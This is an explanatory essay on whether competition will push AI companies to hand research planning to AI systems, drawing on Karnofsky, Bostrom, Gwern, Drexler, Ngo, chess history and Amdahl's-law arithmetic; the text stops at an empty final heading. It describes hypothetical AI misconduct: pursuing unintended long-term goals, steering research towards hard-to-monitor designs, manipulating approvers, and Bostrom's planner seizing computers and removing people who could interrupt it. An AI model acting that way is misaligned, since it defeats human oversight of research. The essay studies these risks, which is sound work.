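# Competitive pressure to automate the human research-planning role

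## The planning role in research and the argument that it will be automated

Research automation means using AI systems to do research: writing code, running experiments, analysing results and, in the most extreme case, deciding what to study. Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use their own models in this way to develop the next ones. People can keep the *planning role*, which consists of choosing research problems, choosing the next experiment, and deciding when to stop or change course. They then hold the aim of a project, give short tasks to AI systems, and revise the plan as results come in. According to one argument about the future of AI research, people will not keep this role for long, because competition will push companies to automate planning too, and an AI that takes over the planning will end up holding the long-term goal.

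### A training run that fails

Suppose a team is training a language model, and at step 40,000 the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, jumps and stays high.

Somebody has to decide whether the cause of the jump is worth finding. The team could return to a copy of the model saved before the jump, skip a stretch of the training data and carry on, which takes a few hours but wouldn't reveal the cause. If the team does want to find it, the possible causes include a faulty machine, a bad stretch of data and a learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step) that is too high. The planner picks a test, in this case restarting from the saved copy with the same data on other machines. To carry out the test, someone writes the script, reserves the machines, launches the job, collects the logs and plots the curve.

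The jump returns at the same step, so a hardware fault looks unlikely. The planner orders two more runs, one without the suspect data and one at a lower learning rate. The jump disappears in both. Perhaps the data does harm only when the learning rate is high. A month of work on that interaction might help every later training run, or it might turn up only a curiosity, and the machines would stand idle in the meantime. A planner who skips the data and closes the investigation is judging how valuable that research would be, which can't be determined from the logs.

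Anthropic separated planning from execution in nearly the same way when it studied how people work with its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on request. Planning meant deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution meant deciding which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

The planning role has three levels, which can change hands separately.

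- *Choosing the problem* settles whether anyone investigates the jump at all. Such choices are rare, and a bad one may take months to show.
- *Re-planning* means revising the sequence of tasks in the light of results while a project is under way. It comes round after every experiment.
- *Stopping* ends a line of work, because the answer is good enough or because the line is dead. Mistakes at this level are hard to see, since nobody runs the experiments that the team gave up.

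All of them draw on *research taste*, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth the effort before the results are known. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the phrase for the ability to pick the right problems and spot dead ends early.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a different distinction, between direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting is deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving decisions where a mistake would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model. Finding out why the loss jumped during training, for example, is almost all direction-setting. A company could therefore require human approval for every decision that needs authorization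 and still automate most of its day-to-day planning.

### Why some proposals leave the goal with people

Some proposals for the safe use of AI in research leave all the planning to people. The AI serves as a *short-horizon worker*, which gets one bounded task at a time and has no responsibility for what follows. For example, it would be told to repeat the run on other machines and report the curve, and its job would end there. People do the *long-horizon goal-holding*, meaning they keep an objective over weeks or months and choose present steps by their effect on it.

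The reasoning starts from the fact that developers currently have no reliable way to train a model to pursue the goals they intend. A system that holds a wrong goal for months can serve it through many steps that each look sensible on their own. If a system has no goal beyond its present task, it has much less to gain from producing a misleading chart, and a person can compare the chart with the request. Pistillo and colleagues add that wrong goals may be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow operational tasks. For example, an AI could steer research towards model designs that are hard for people to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources, and neither would look like a bug.

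The protection is partial because a single short task can do damage, and a long series of them may add up to a result nobody chose.

The arrangement also takes time, which can be measured as latency or throughput. *Latency* is the time one research cycle takes, from choosing a test to reading its result. *Throughput* is the number of cycles finished per unit of time. If the repeat run takes two hours and the planner looks at it the next morning, the latency is most of a day, however fast the worker was. Running ten investigations in parallel would raise throughput without changing the latency of each. A *bottleneck* is the step whose speed or capacity limits the whole process. A human planner could become a bottleneck for latency by answering slowly, or for throughput by having too little attention for the number of projects.

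### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

To judge how much of research AI has taken over, we need some account of what research consists of. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho offered a first version in June 2026, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI notes that posts in this newsletter give their authors' views and not necessarily its own.

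The O*NET in the title is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. The first task listed in its closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. This task is too broad to help track automation.

The new list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. OpenAI later sorted the work of its coding agents by the same scheme, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the categories as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings.

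Each category splits into subcategories. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring runs, which means watching them in progress, catching problems as they emerge and correcting them. The failed training run starts there, but investigating it soon involves other categories, because someone has to design the tests, build the scripts and analyse the curves. Research decisions have their own entries, and Pistillo and colleagues mention three: which experiment to run next, whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project, and what to put into the main model. They also point out that the list has no entry for safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

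Epoch AI split a task wherever it expected AI to take over the parts at very different times. It divided tasks that need taste more finely, because people disagree about how far AI can supply taste. Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, and describes these ratings as quite subjective. The right-hand column below gives ratings on this scale for the failed run.

| Level | Meaning | In the failed training run |
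|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs alone |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for lookups or brainstorming, with no change in how the work goes or who does it | The engineer asks a chatbot for common causes of a jump in the loss |
| 2 | Assists: a real speed-up on parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the script, and the engineer checks it and runs the test |
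| 3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI carries out each test that the engineer orders, and the engineer orders the next |
| 4 | Leads: AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for the cause, AI chooses the tests and proposes a fix, and the engineer approves it |
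| 5 | Autonomous: end to end, with little or no human involvement | AI notices the jump, finds the cause and restarts the run |

These are the *automation levels*, which Anthropic labels AL0 to AL5 in its own measurements. The important step for the planning role is from AL3 to AL4, when the AI takes over re-planning within the task. Pistillo and colleagues similarly interpret AL4 as the level at which people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions on the way to a goal. How much planning the AI takes over depends on the size of the task. It takes over very little if it leads the writing of a plotting script, but a good deal if it leads the whole investigation. Company-wide averages can also mislead, because people may still take part in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in a particular line of research.

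"Level 5" can describe an AI that has no say over the research goal or one that sets it. On Epoch's wording, an AI could watch training runs at AL5 without ever having chosen a research problem. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a more demanding version from Anthropic, in which an AL5 system identifies the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, uses another scale, whose highest level begins when the AI forms research objectives for itself.

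The term *recursive self-improvement* is similarly ambiguous. Strictly, it means AI systems designing and building their own successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it more loosely, for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Only the looser sense is compatible with people doing all the planning.

### The argument in five links

Pistillo and colleagues make most of the argument that the planning role will be automated. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once AI agents do most of the work, the steps people still do slow it down. Each further step of automation then brings a larger speed-up than the last (Amdahl's law), and holding back becomes a greater disadvantage. The disadvantage is greatest where companies compete and an early lead could become permanent. The argument is a chain of five claims, and evidence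 for one need not support the next.

1. **Execution gets much faster.** AI systems write the code, launch the experiments and collect the results in a fraction of the time that people needed. The quantity to measure is the time from the order for an experiment to a usable result. If that time hardly falls, the link is false. A training run that needs three weeks of computing needs them whoever wrote the script, and code that arrives in minutes saves little if an engineer then spends a day repairing it.

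2. **Human planning becomes the bottleneck.** Finished results lie waiting until a person says what comes next. Evidence that computing power, data or the checking of AI's work causes the delay would count against this. So would planners who keep up by ordering tests in batches, with instructions for each likely outcome. Idle agents do not establish the link by themselves, because an agent that waits for permission to run a command is not waiting for a plan.

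3. **AI can plan well enough.** This is a lower bar than planning as well as the best researchers, since a planner that answers in minutes can afford some wasted experiments. How many it can afford depends on their price. The link fails if projects under AI planning, with the same computing budget and the same number of weeks, keep producing less than projects under human planning, and newer models do not close the gap. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which deals with AI agents in social science, takes the opposing view about the choice of problem. It grants that AI can generate options for a research plan but calls the judgement behind new research questions "irreducibly human".

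4. **Competition rewards those who hand planning over.** A company that kept its human planners and held its place against rivals that had automated theirs would be a counterexample. If companies with capable AI planners all held back, by agreement or under a law, that would show that the pressure can be resisted, though it might still exist. There is also the possibility that a company automates planning with no rival in sight, simply to save money. In that case the handover happens and competition did not cause it.

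5. **The AI that takes over holds a long-term goal.** When the planning passes to an AI, the aim passes with it. This is false if a series of short-horizon workers can do the planning, each of which reads the written record of the project, proposes the next experiment and ends there, while the aim stays in a document that people write and can change. The hard part is to say whether such a series, taken as a whole, keeps an objective after all. It would be a sign of one if the series gave up quick results for the sake of later ones that nobody had asked for, or went on serving an old aim after people had changed the document. If neither happened in projects that lasted for weeks, the link would be in trouble.

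The last of these links has the weakest reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues treat it mainly as a danger of the handover, since agents that define research agendas could steer the whole process towards goals their developers never intended. If this link is wrong and the rest of the argument is right, people lose much of the planning work but still set the aim, which is a far milder outcome.

The strength of the argument also varies with the level of planning. The case that humans are a bottleneck is strongest for re-planning, which happens after every result, so a slow human answer delays everything. Choosing the problem may take a few days in a project of several months, so automating it would save little time, yet that choice is where a wrong long-term goal could do the most harm. The decisions that companies are under the most pressure to automate are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous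 ones to automate. A company might automate re-planning to keep up with its rivals, while speed gives it little reason to automate the rest.

A handover may also be hard to recognise from outside. *Formal direction* is the right to decide what is done, and *effective direction* is actually shaping it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision, since people reviewing options prepared by an agent tend to approve what it proposes. The engineer who signs off the AI's fix for the failed run has formal direction. She has effective direction only if she understands the alternatives well enough to reject a bad fix, and an observer could not tell from her signature whether she does.

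## Early proposals to keep goals with people, and the reply that agents would win

People were proposing to keep decisions in human hands well before AI systems could run experiments. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He distinguished *tools* from *agents*. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure of success, given the available data. A tool then presents the result to a person, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action.

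His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He argued that almost all software can run this way, because programmers can separate the step that picks an action from the step that executes it. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this debate meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. But he was not highly confident that intelligence can always be separated into these steps. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the distinction with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. A tool would show both plans to a person.

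Karnofsky's tool may plan a whole project but carries out nothing, which makes it almost the reverse of a short-horizon worker. For the failed training run, a tool would list the possible tests, score them and recommend an order, and the engineer would choose a test and run it herself. Laboratories now use coding agents that write and launch the scripts, so these are agents by Karnofsky's definition even when they get one small task at a time. His proposal protects the person's right to decide but does not specify how much of the thinking she does.

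The proposal is hard to apply to research, because running an experiment is a way of collecting data. Karnofsky treated the tool's data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool would explain what to collect and why, and a person would decide. But he also allowed developers to remove particular human reviews once experience had shown that the AI's proposals for collecting data worked as intended. In a laboratory, those reviews make up much of re-planning, so this exception could eventually cover most of the decisions the restriction was meant to keep with people.

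Karnofsky considered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway, and he did not deny it. He thought a programmer who released an AGI as an agent to win would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer to one reckless programmer, but it helps less against a company that drops reviews one at a time because each looks safe to drop.

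### Planning inside a tool

Critics doubted that a capable AI tool would remain a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity Karnofsky had criticised, had already argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge. Karnofsky found this argument too vague to answer his comparison with ordinary software. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky renamed the tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

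The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, lists the "castes" into which he sorted AI systems, including oracles, which only answer questions, and tools. In passages that Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom imagined a programmer who states what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a solution. On a hard problem, the software also has to decide how to search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the search. Bostrom concluded that it could be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria will determine what it does.

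A research planner also decides which areas to explore first and what data to gather. A company that asks an AI for a solution, rather than a list of options, has therefore delegated re-planning, whatever it calls the system. But Bostrom's catastrophic plan is a thought experiment, and it requires a search that ranges far beyond the problem. An AI that can only choose among a dozen tests of a training run could re-plan without any such plan being among its options.

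Bostrom also gave an economic reason for agents. Writing special-purpose software for every task would take so long that some tasks would change before anyone finished. Software that could learn new tasks, and discover "new tasks in need of doing", would have a great advantage. In research, discovering such tasks amounts to choosing which problems to work on.

### Gwern's two arguments

Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, which he has since revised, that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. He gave two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

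The economic argument is that a person in the loop adds expense and limits how fast the system can run. In high-speed financial trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed, so replacing the overseer with even an inferior AI may be worthwhile. People who only supervise a job can also lose their skill at it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation, until they introduce more errors than they correct. And most customers want the result itself, while a tool gives them only advice on how to get it.

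Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. One of his own examples, Knight Capital, shows why a company might hold back. When its trading software went wrong, losses mounted while people were still looking for the fault. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book on AI risk, applies the economic argument to today's laboratories and says they are making their AI agentic because this makes business sense and users want it.

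The capability argument is that choosing actions also makes a system more intelligent. Actions here include choosing which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always decline to act, and that in some situations it can do more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring.

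Choosing each test based on earlier results can save many runs. Suppose the team wants to find the learning rate at which its training run breaks down, and divides the range into 100 steps. Testing every boundary between steps takes 99 runs. A planner who starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each result needs only seven, because 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100. In general, locating such a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests on a fixed plan, but only about log₂(1/ε) if each test depends on the last. Gwern cites a result of the same form for the number of examples a learning program needs.

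The capability argument has less bearing on research planning than Gwern's examples might suggest. Most of them concern choices inside a computation or a training process, and a short-horizon worker could make all of those choices. The search for the learning rate does involve planning, and it saves runs by re-planning after each one. But the number of runs is the same whether a person or an AI picks the next one. A person adds waiting time, which is the economic argument again. She could also make fewer decisions by ordering nine runs at once and then nine more within the band where the breakdown occurred, for a total of 18 runs with one decision in between.

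The pressure to automate re-planning therefore comes mainly from the economic argument. The capability argument would matter more if AI could learn to plan well only by making plans and experiencing the results. AlphaGo's history suggests something like this, but language models are evidence against it. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents well after training only to predict text, and he takes this as a sign that agent-like behaviour can arise inside a tool. It also shows that a system can become quite capable without choosing its own data.

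### Drexler's answer: many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could take the form of *comprehensive AI services* instead of one general agent. These would be a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task and that together could do anything a general intelligence could, including developing new services. In a 2018 EA Global talk on the same ideas, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

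One of Drexler's examples was medical research, which includes developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and managing projects, with roles for physicians, regulators and legislatures. He found it hard to see why developers would treat all of this as a single task for one system to learn. The law also typically requires human oversight of clinical work.

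Drexler answered the worry that people slow research down by separating three kinds of human involvement. *Participation* means acting inside the research loop, where a person can cause delay. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means observing information flow, resource use and the capabilities of what the research produces, so that people can intervene for safety. Participation is optional, and guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop and need not slow it.

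Competition would then push companies to hand over only the decisions where speed is critical. In missile guidance or financial trading, waiting for a person can mean losing. A strategy guides action over a long time, so people have time to decide on it themselves. They also have good reason to, because the stakes are higher and the criteria may be ambiguous. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one. A strategy chosen slowly can still include very fast responses. US nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, and it provides for immediate retaliation.

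Re-planning lies between these cases. It rarely has to happen within milliseconds, but it recurs after every result. Drexler's account of the research loop implies that a laboratory can stop having people re-plan, because choosing each next experiment is a form of participation, and a laboratory can drop participation. Despite the contrasting titles of their works, he and Gwern therefore both leave room for AI to take over re-planning where speed matters. They disagree about whether AI will also come to choose the objectives.

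Two parts of Drexler's answer look fragile. He thought a fast research loop could be safe partly because basic AI research need not affect the outside world directly. This safety depends on containing the research, since an AI that writes and launches training code is already acting on real computers.

The other weak point is the list of options. Suppose a client follows an AI's advice with probability *p*, gains *v* if she follows it and gains nothing otherwise. If developers train the AI to maximise *p* × *v*, it can score higher by becoming more persuasive, even if its advice gets somewhat worse. Drexler proposed training for *v* alone, which persuasion doesn't raise. But he acknowledged that competition will often favour AI that manipulates people's choices, since developers succeed when their systems' advice is in demand. A person choosing from a list made by such a system would formally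 set the direction but might have little real influence over it.

### Whether integrated agents would outcompete services

Drexler's answer works only if a collection of services can perform about as well as one integrated agent. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted this after several conversations with him. Ngo was sympathetic to the view that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything, but he was more worried about the period after that. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

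His example of a task that is hard to divide was writing his own post. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept updating as he wrote. He could not see how to split this work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Drexler's scheme also requires each service to perform a specific, known task, whereas machine learning has often worked better when a system's internal divisions emerge from training.

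Investigating the failed training run is similar in some ways. An engineer who has watched the earlier tests carries suspicions from one to the next, and a brief request for another run leaves most of them out. A good written record might fill the gap, but how much of this it can convey is an empirical question, and Ngo's evidence is his own experience of writing.

Services also need something to combine them and allocate the work. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably training over very long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. It might then pursue a goal of its own through services that are each safely bounded. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which would leave them still disagreeing about whether the divided system can compete.

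Drexler also thought that an organisation's senior decision-makers would keep their authority. Ngo replied that there is no reason to have a chief executive who cannot improve on the strategic advice of one AI or the execution of another. The company could then become a single system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

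Drexler's own report includes an exception for leaders, who may lose their positions when more powerful people stop trusting them. Shareholders could remove a chief executive for this reason, but they would gain little speed by doing so if most of her decisions can wait a day.

### Chess as a precedent

An early record of people and AI choosing moves together comes from "advanced chess", in which each player consults chess programs called engines. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to engines but still contributed a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made errors, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern's history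 is an outline without match results, but correspondence chess gives it some support.

Correspondence players can spend days on a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. A human's slowness is therefore almost no disadvantage to a team, and the human's value depends on whether their judgement improves the moves. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written after he won the 32nd world championship, Jon Edwards (2023) describes how human judgement used to improve them. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which the engines could not search far enough ahead to evaluate. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, with a new move that at first appears to lose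 a piece.

Edwards believes that engines based on neural networks have changed everything. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with +2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. The next final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with ten players sharing the title. Gian-Maria Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player had died.

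Edwards still sees some hope for people in slow manoeuvres. Against Sergey Osipov in the world final, he followed a four-step plan to lure Black's pawns forward, and one advance took 37 moves to bring about. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, long enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried another approach, but the game still ended in a draw.

These draws are limited evidence against human planners. Both sides use engines, and chess between very strong players tends towards a draw, so a small human contribution would be hard to detect. A direct test would match human-engine teams against engines alone on equal hardware, and neither Edwards nor Tani reports such a test. Still, careful players with plenty of time and good reason to look for an advantage now hardly ever find one.

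Chess also has a goal fixed by its rules and a quick, certain result, so an engine can play enormous numbers of games against itself and learn from each one. A research team has to decide what it wants to find out, and it may change its mind along the way. It learns late, if at all, whether it chose a good problem.

Some parts of AI research are more like chess than others. Reducing a model's prediction error within a fixed computing budget, for example, has a clear goal and a score at the end of every run, so the chess record suggests that human help with it would become less valuable as AI improves. The chess record is much weaker evidence about deciding whether a jump in the loss deserves a month of investigation, because that decision has no comparable score.

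## A worked example: what a human planner costs a laboratory in speed

Research has no rules that give every competitor days for each move, as correspondence chess does. How much a human planner slows a laboratory depends mainly on how much of each research cycle the planning takes up, and that share grows as AI speeds up the rest of the cycle.

The arithmetic comes from computing. Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer does little for the parts of a program that cannot use them. The formula that bears his name, Amdahl's law, applies to any process in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

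1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *f*).

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days. A person spends one day reading the last results and choosing the next experiment, and running it takes the other nine. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Execution | Planning | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up | Planning's share of the cycle |
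|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1 day | 10 days | none | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1 day | 1.9 days | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1 day | 1.09 days | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 100 times faster | 5 times faster | 0.29 days | 34 times | 69% |

While a person does the planning, the laboratory can never become more than ten times faster. The benefit of replacing her grows as execution gets faster. At the start, planning five times faster would cut the cycle only from 10 days to 9.2. Once execution is 100 times faster, the same change makes the laboratory 3.8 times faster. A company could therefore reject an AI planner one year and badly want the same one the next.

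Amdahl's law treats the amount of work in each cycle as fixed, but a laboratory can change it. If execution becomes ten times faster, the planner can order ten times as many experiments at once and keep the ten-day cycle. The laboratory then does in ten days what would previously have taken 91, a speed-up of 9.1 instead of 5.3, and planning still takes a tenth of the time. This takes extra computing, as in the search for the learning rate, where two batches took 18 runs instead of seven.

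### Parallel projects

A planner can also run several projects at once. While the first project spends nine days in execution, she plans nine others. Each cycle still takes ten days, but the laboratory now finishes one a day instead of one every ten days.

If execution then becomes 100 times faster, the latency of each project can fall to 1.09 days. Throughput does not change, because a planner who already fills her days with ten projects still plans one cycle a day. The speed-up of 9.2 in the table applies to a planner with a single project, who used to spend most of her time waiting.

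The planner's hours of attention limit throughput. Suppose the day it takes to plan a cycle includes only an hour and a half of thought, and the results sit unread for the rest of the day while she does other things. She could plan five cycles in a working day of seven and a half hours, so a laboratory with enough projects could keep the waiting from reducing its total output. To plan a sixth cycle that day, it would have to hire another planner or have her think less about each one.

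In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models a laboratory whose leader divides one unit of attention among projects. A project with execution *E* and attention *t* produces *E*^β × (*Ct*)^(1−β), where *C* is the leader's ability to judge and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution. Total output is highest when the leader divides attention in proportion to execution, and it then equals *C*^(1−β) × *X*^β, where *X* is the total execution across all projects. The number of projects does not appear in this formula, so splitting the same total execution among more projects does not reduce output, even though the leader's attention is divided among more of them.

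With Fourie's benchmark value of β = 0.6, ten times as much execution produces four times the output, and a hundred times as much produces 16 times. Returns diminish but have no ceiling, because extra execution can always make up for some lost attention. In the ten-day cycle it can't, because each experiment needs a full day of planning. Real laboratories probably fall between these two cases, depending on how much experiments suffer when a planner gives them less thought. Fourie assumes a range for β of 0.4 to 0.8 without measuring it. Across that range, ten times the execution produces 2.5 to 6.3 times the output.

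### Experiments that need days of computing

The example so far assumes that execution time shrinks almost to nothing, which is impossible when the computing takes days. If every experiment needs at least two days of computing, a cycle takes 3 days with the human planner and 2.2 days with an AI that plans five times faster. Handing planning to the AI then makes the laboratory 1.4 times faster, rather than 3.8 times. For a three-week training run, the gain is 4%.

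Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A company can shorten its experiments by testing ideas on smaller models. But the paper also cites evidence that progress in algorithms has been faster for large models than for small ones, so a small test may miss an improvement that matters at full size.

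A large laboratory also has good reason to keep its chips busy. While one project waits for its planner, another project's job can run on the same machines. If the queue of jobs never empties, the chips alone determine how many experiments the laboratory completes in a week, and a faster planner doesn't increase that number. A planner, whether human or AI, can then add value only by choosing better experiments.

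### How good an AI planner has to be

A simple condition gives the number of poor experiments that a fast AI planner can afford. Let *q* be the average value of an experiment that the AI chooses, divided by the average value of one that the person chooses. Let *T*ₐ and *T*ₕ be the lengths of the cycle under the AI and the human planner. In the time the person completes one experiment, the AI completes *T*ₕ/*T*ₐ of them, each worth *q* times as much. The AI planner therefore produces more whenever *q* × *T*ₕ/*T*ₐ is greater than 1, which means

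*q* > *T*ₐ/*T*ₕ.

| Situation | Human planner | AI planner | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution takes 0.09 days | 1.09 days | 0.29 days | 0.27 |
| Experiments need 2 days of computing | 3 days | 2.2 days | 0.73 |
| The same, with half a day of human review for each AI plan | 3 days | 2.7 days | 0.90 |
| Experiments need 3 weeks of computing | 22 days | 21.2 days | 0.96 |
| Chips are always fully used | no effect | no effect | 1 |

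When extra experiments take almost no resources, an AI planner can waste nearly three-quarters of them and still match a good human, but when the chips are always busy, it has to choose experiments at least as well as the human. In the third row, half a day of human review uses up most of the time the AI planner saved, so a company that wants the speed has a reason to drop the review as well.

Most laboratories probably fall between the extremes of idle chips and a queue that never empties. If human planners keep the chips busy for a share *u* of the time, a faster planner lets the laboratory run at most 1/*u* times as many experiments. The AI planner then needs a *q* above the larger of *T*ₐ/*T*ₕ and *u*. With two-day experiments and chips that are 90% busy, the threshold is 0.90 instead of 0.73.

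Saving on salaries lowers the threshold a little. Suppose planners' pay makes up 5% of a budget that otherwise goes entirely on computing. A company that replaced them and bought more computing could run about 5% more experiments, so even if its chips were already fully used, the AI would need a *q* of only 0.95. The AI planner's own use of chips raises the threshold.

*q* is the hardest quantity to measure. Companies can compare models with their researchers on single decisions, but an average may not show how the mistakes are spread. Ten human planners with different blind spots will miss different things, while ten copies of one AI may all neglect the same promising idea. A company that never runs the neglected experiment will have no record of the loss, so it may overestimate *q*.

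### Automating a step that people do better

There is another reason to give AI a step that people do better, and it would apply even without time pressure. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step without AI, or have AI do it and then check the output. A company can also join several neighbouring steps into a *chain*, in which AI passes its output from one step to the next and a person checks only the final output.

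Checking is then a cost of the whole chain, however many steps it has. If one attempt takes a person *t* hours to request and check, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, she repeats the chain until everything works, and the expected time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … ).

A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often.

In the earlier example of the failed training run, one round of the investigation consists of analysing the curves, choosing the next test and launching it. Suppose the AI succeeds at the analysis and the launch 95% of the time but picks a sensible test only 80% of the time. The engineer spends an hour each time she asks the AI to do a step and checks the result. She is the better planner because choosing the test herself also takes an hour, whereas having the AI choose and checking its choice would take 1/0.8 = 1.25 hours on average.

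If she keeps that step, the round takes her 1/0.95 + 1 + 1/0.95 = 3.1 hours. If she hands over all three steps and checks only the result, it takes 1/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.4 hours. Taking the step back would save her time only if the AI's success rate at choosing tests fell below 36%. Her planning splits the AI's work into two separate handovers, and avoiding that split saves more time than the AI's poorer choices waste.

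Chaining is not always faster. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, steps that AI always gets right alternate with steps it gets right only 10% of the time. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand, or 1 unit to request from the AI and check. Chaining an easy, a hard and another easy step would take 10 units, but leaving the hard one to a person takes 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, so people keep the hard steps.

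Another of their examples looks more like research planning. It has a short first step that needs a lot of skill and is difficult for the AI, followed by a long step that needs little skill. As the AI improves, the company first uses it only for the long step, and costs fall gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Then the company puts both steps into one chain, with a less skilled and cheaper worker checking the end result, and costs begin to fall steeply towards 2. The company makes this switch when the AI succeeds about 77% of the time on an easy step but only about 21% of the time on the difficult one. If companies behave like this, people might keep the planning role through years of improvement in AI and then lose it in a single reorganisation.

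Two assumptions in this model are doubtful for research. The first is that the person at the end of the chain can see when something went wrong. A badly chosen experiment can run perfectly and produce a clean curve that doesn't reveal the bad choice. The second is that repeating the chain takes only human time. With two-day experiments, the engineer's chain would need 2.8 days of computing on average, against 2.1 days if she chose the tests. She would save 1.7 hours of her own time but use another 16 hours of machine time, which might not be worthwhile on a large cluster.

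Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in existing jobs. They combined task descriptions from O*NET with records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's models. Tasks done by AI tended to be next to each other in the workflow. Among similar tasks in different occupations, those whose neighbouring tasks were done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves. This fits the model, but a language model supplied the order of tasks in each occupation, and the data provide little evidence about AI laboratories in particular.

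### Whether a lead in speed compounds

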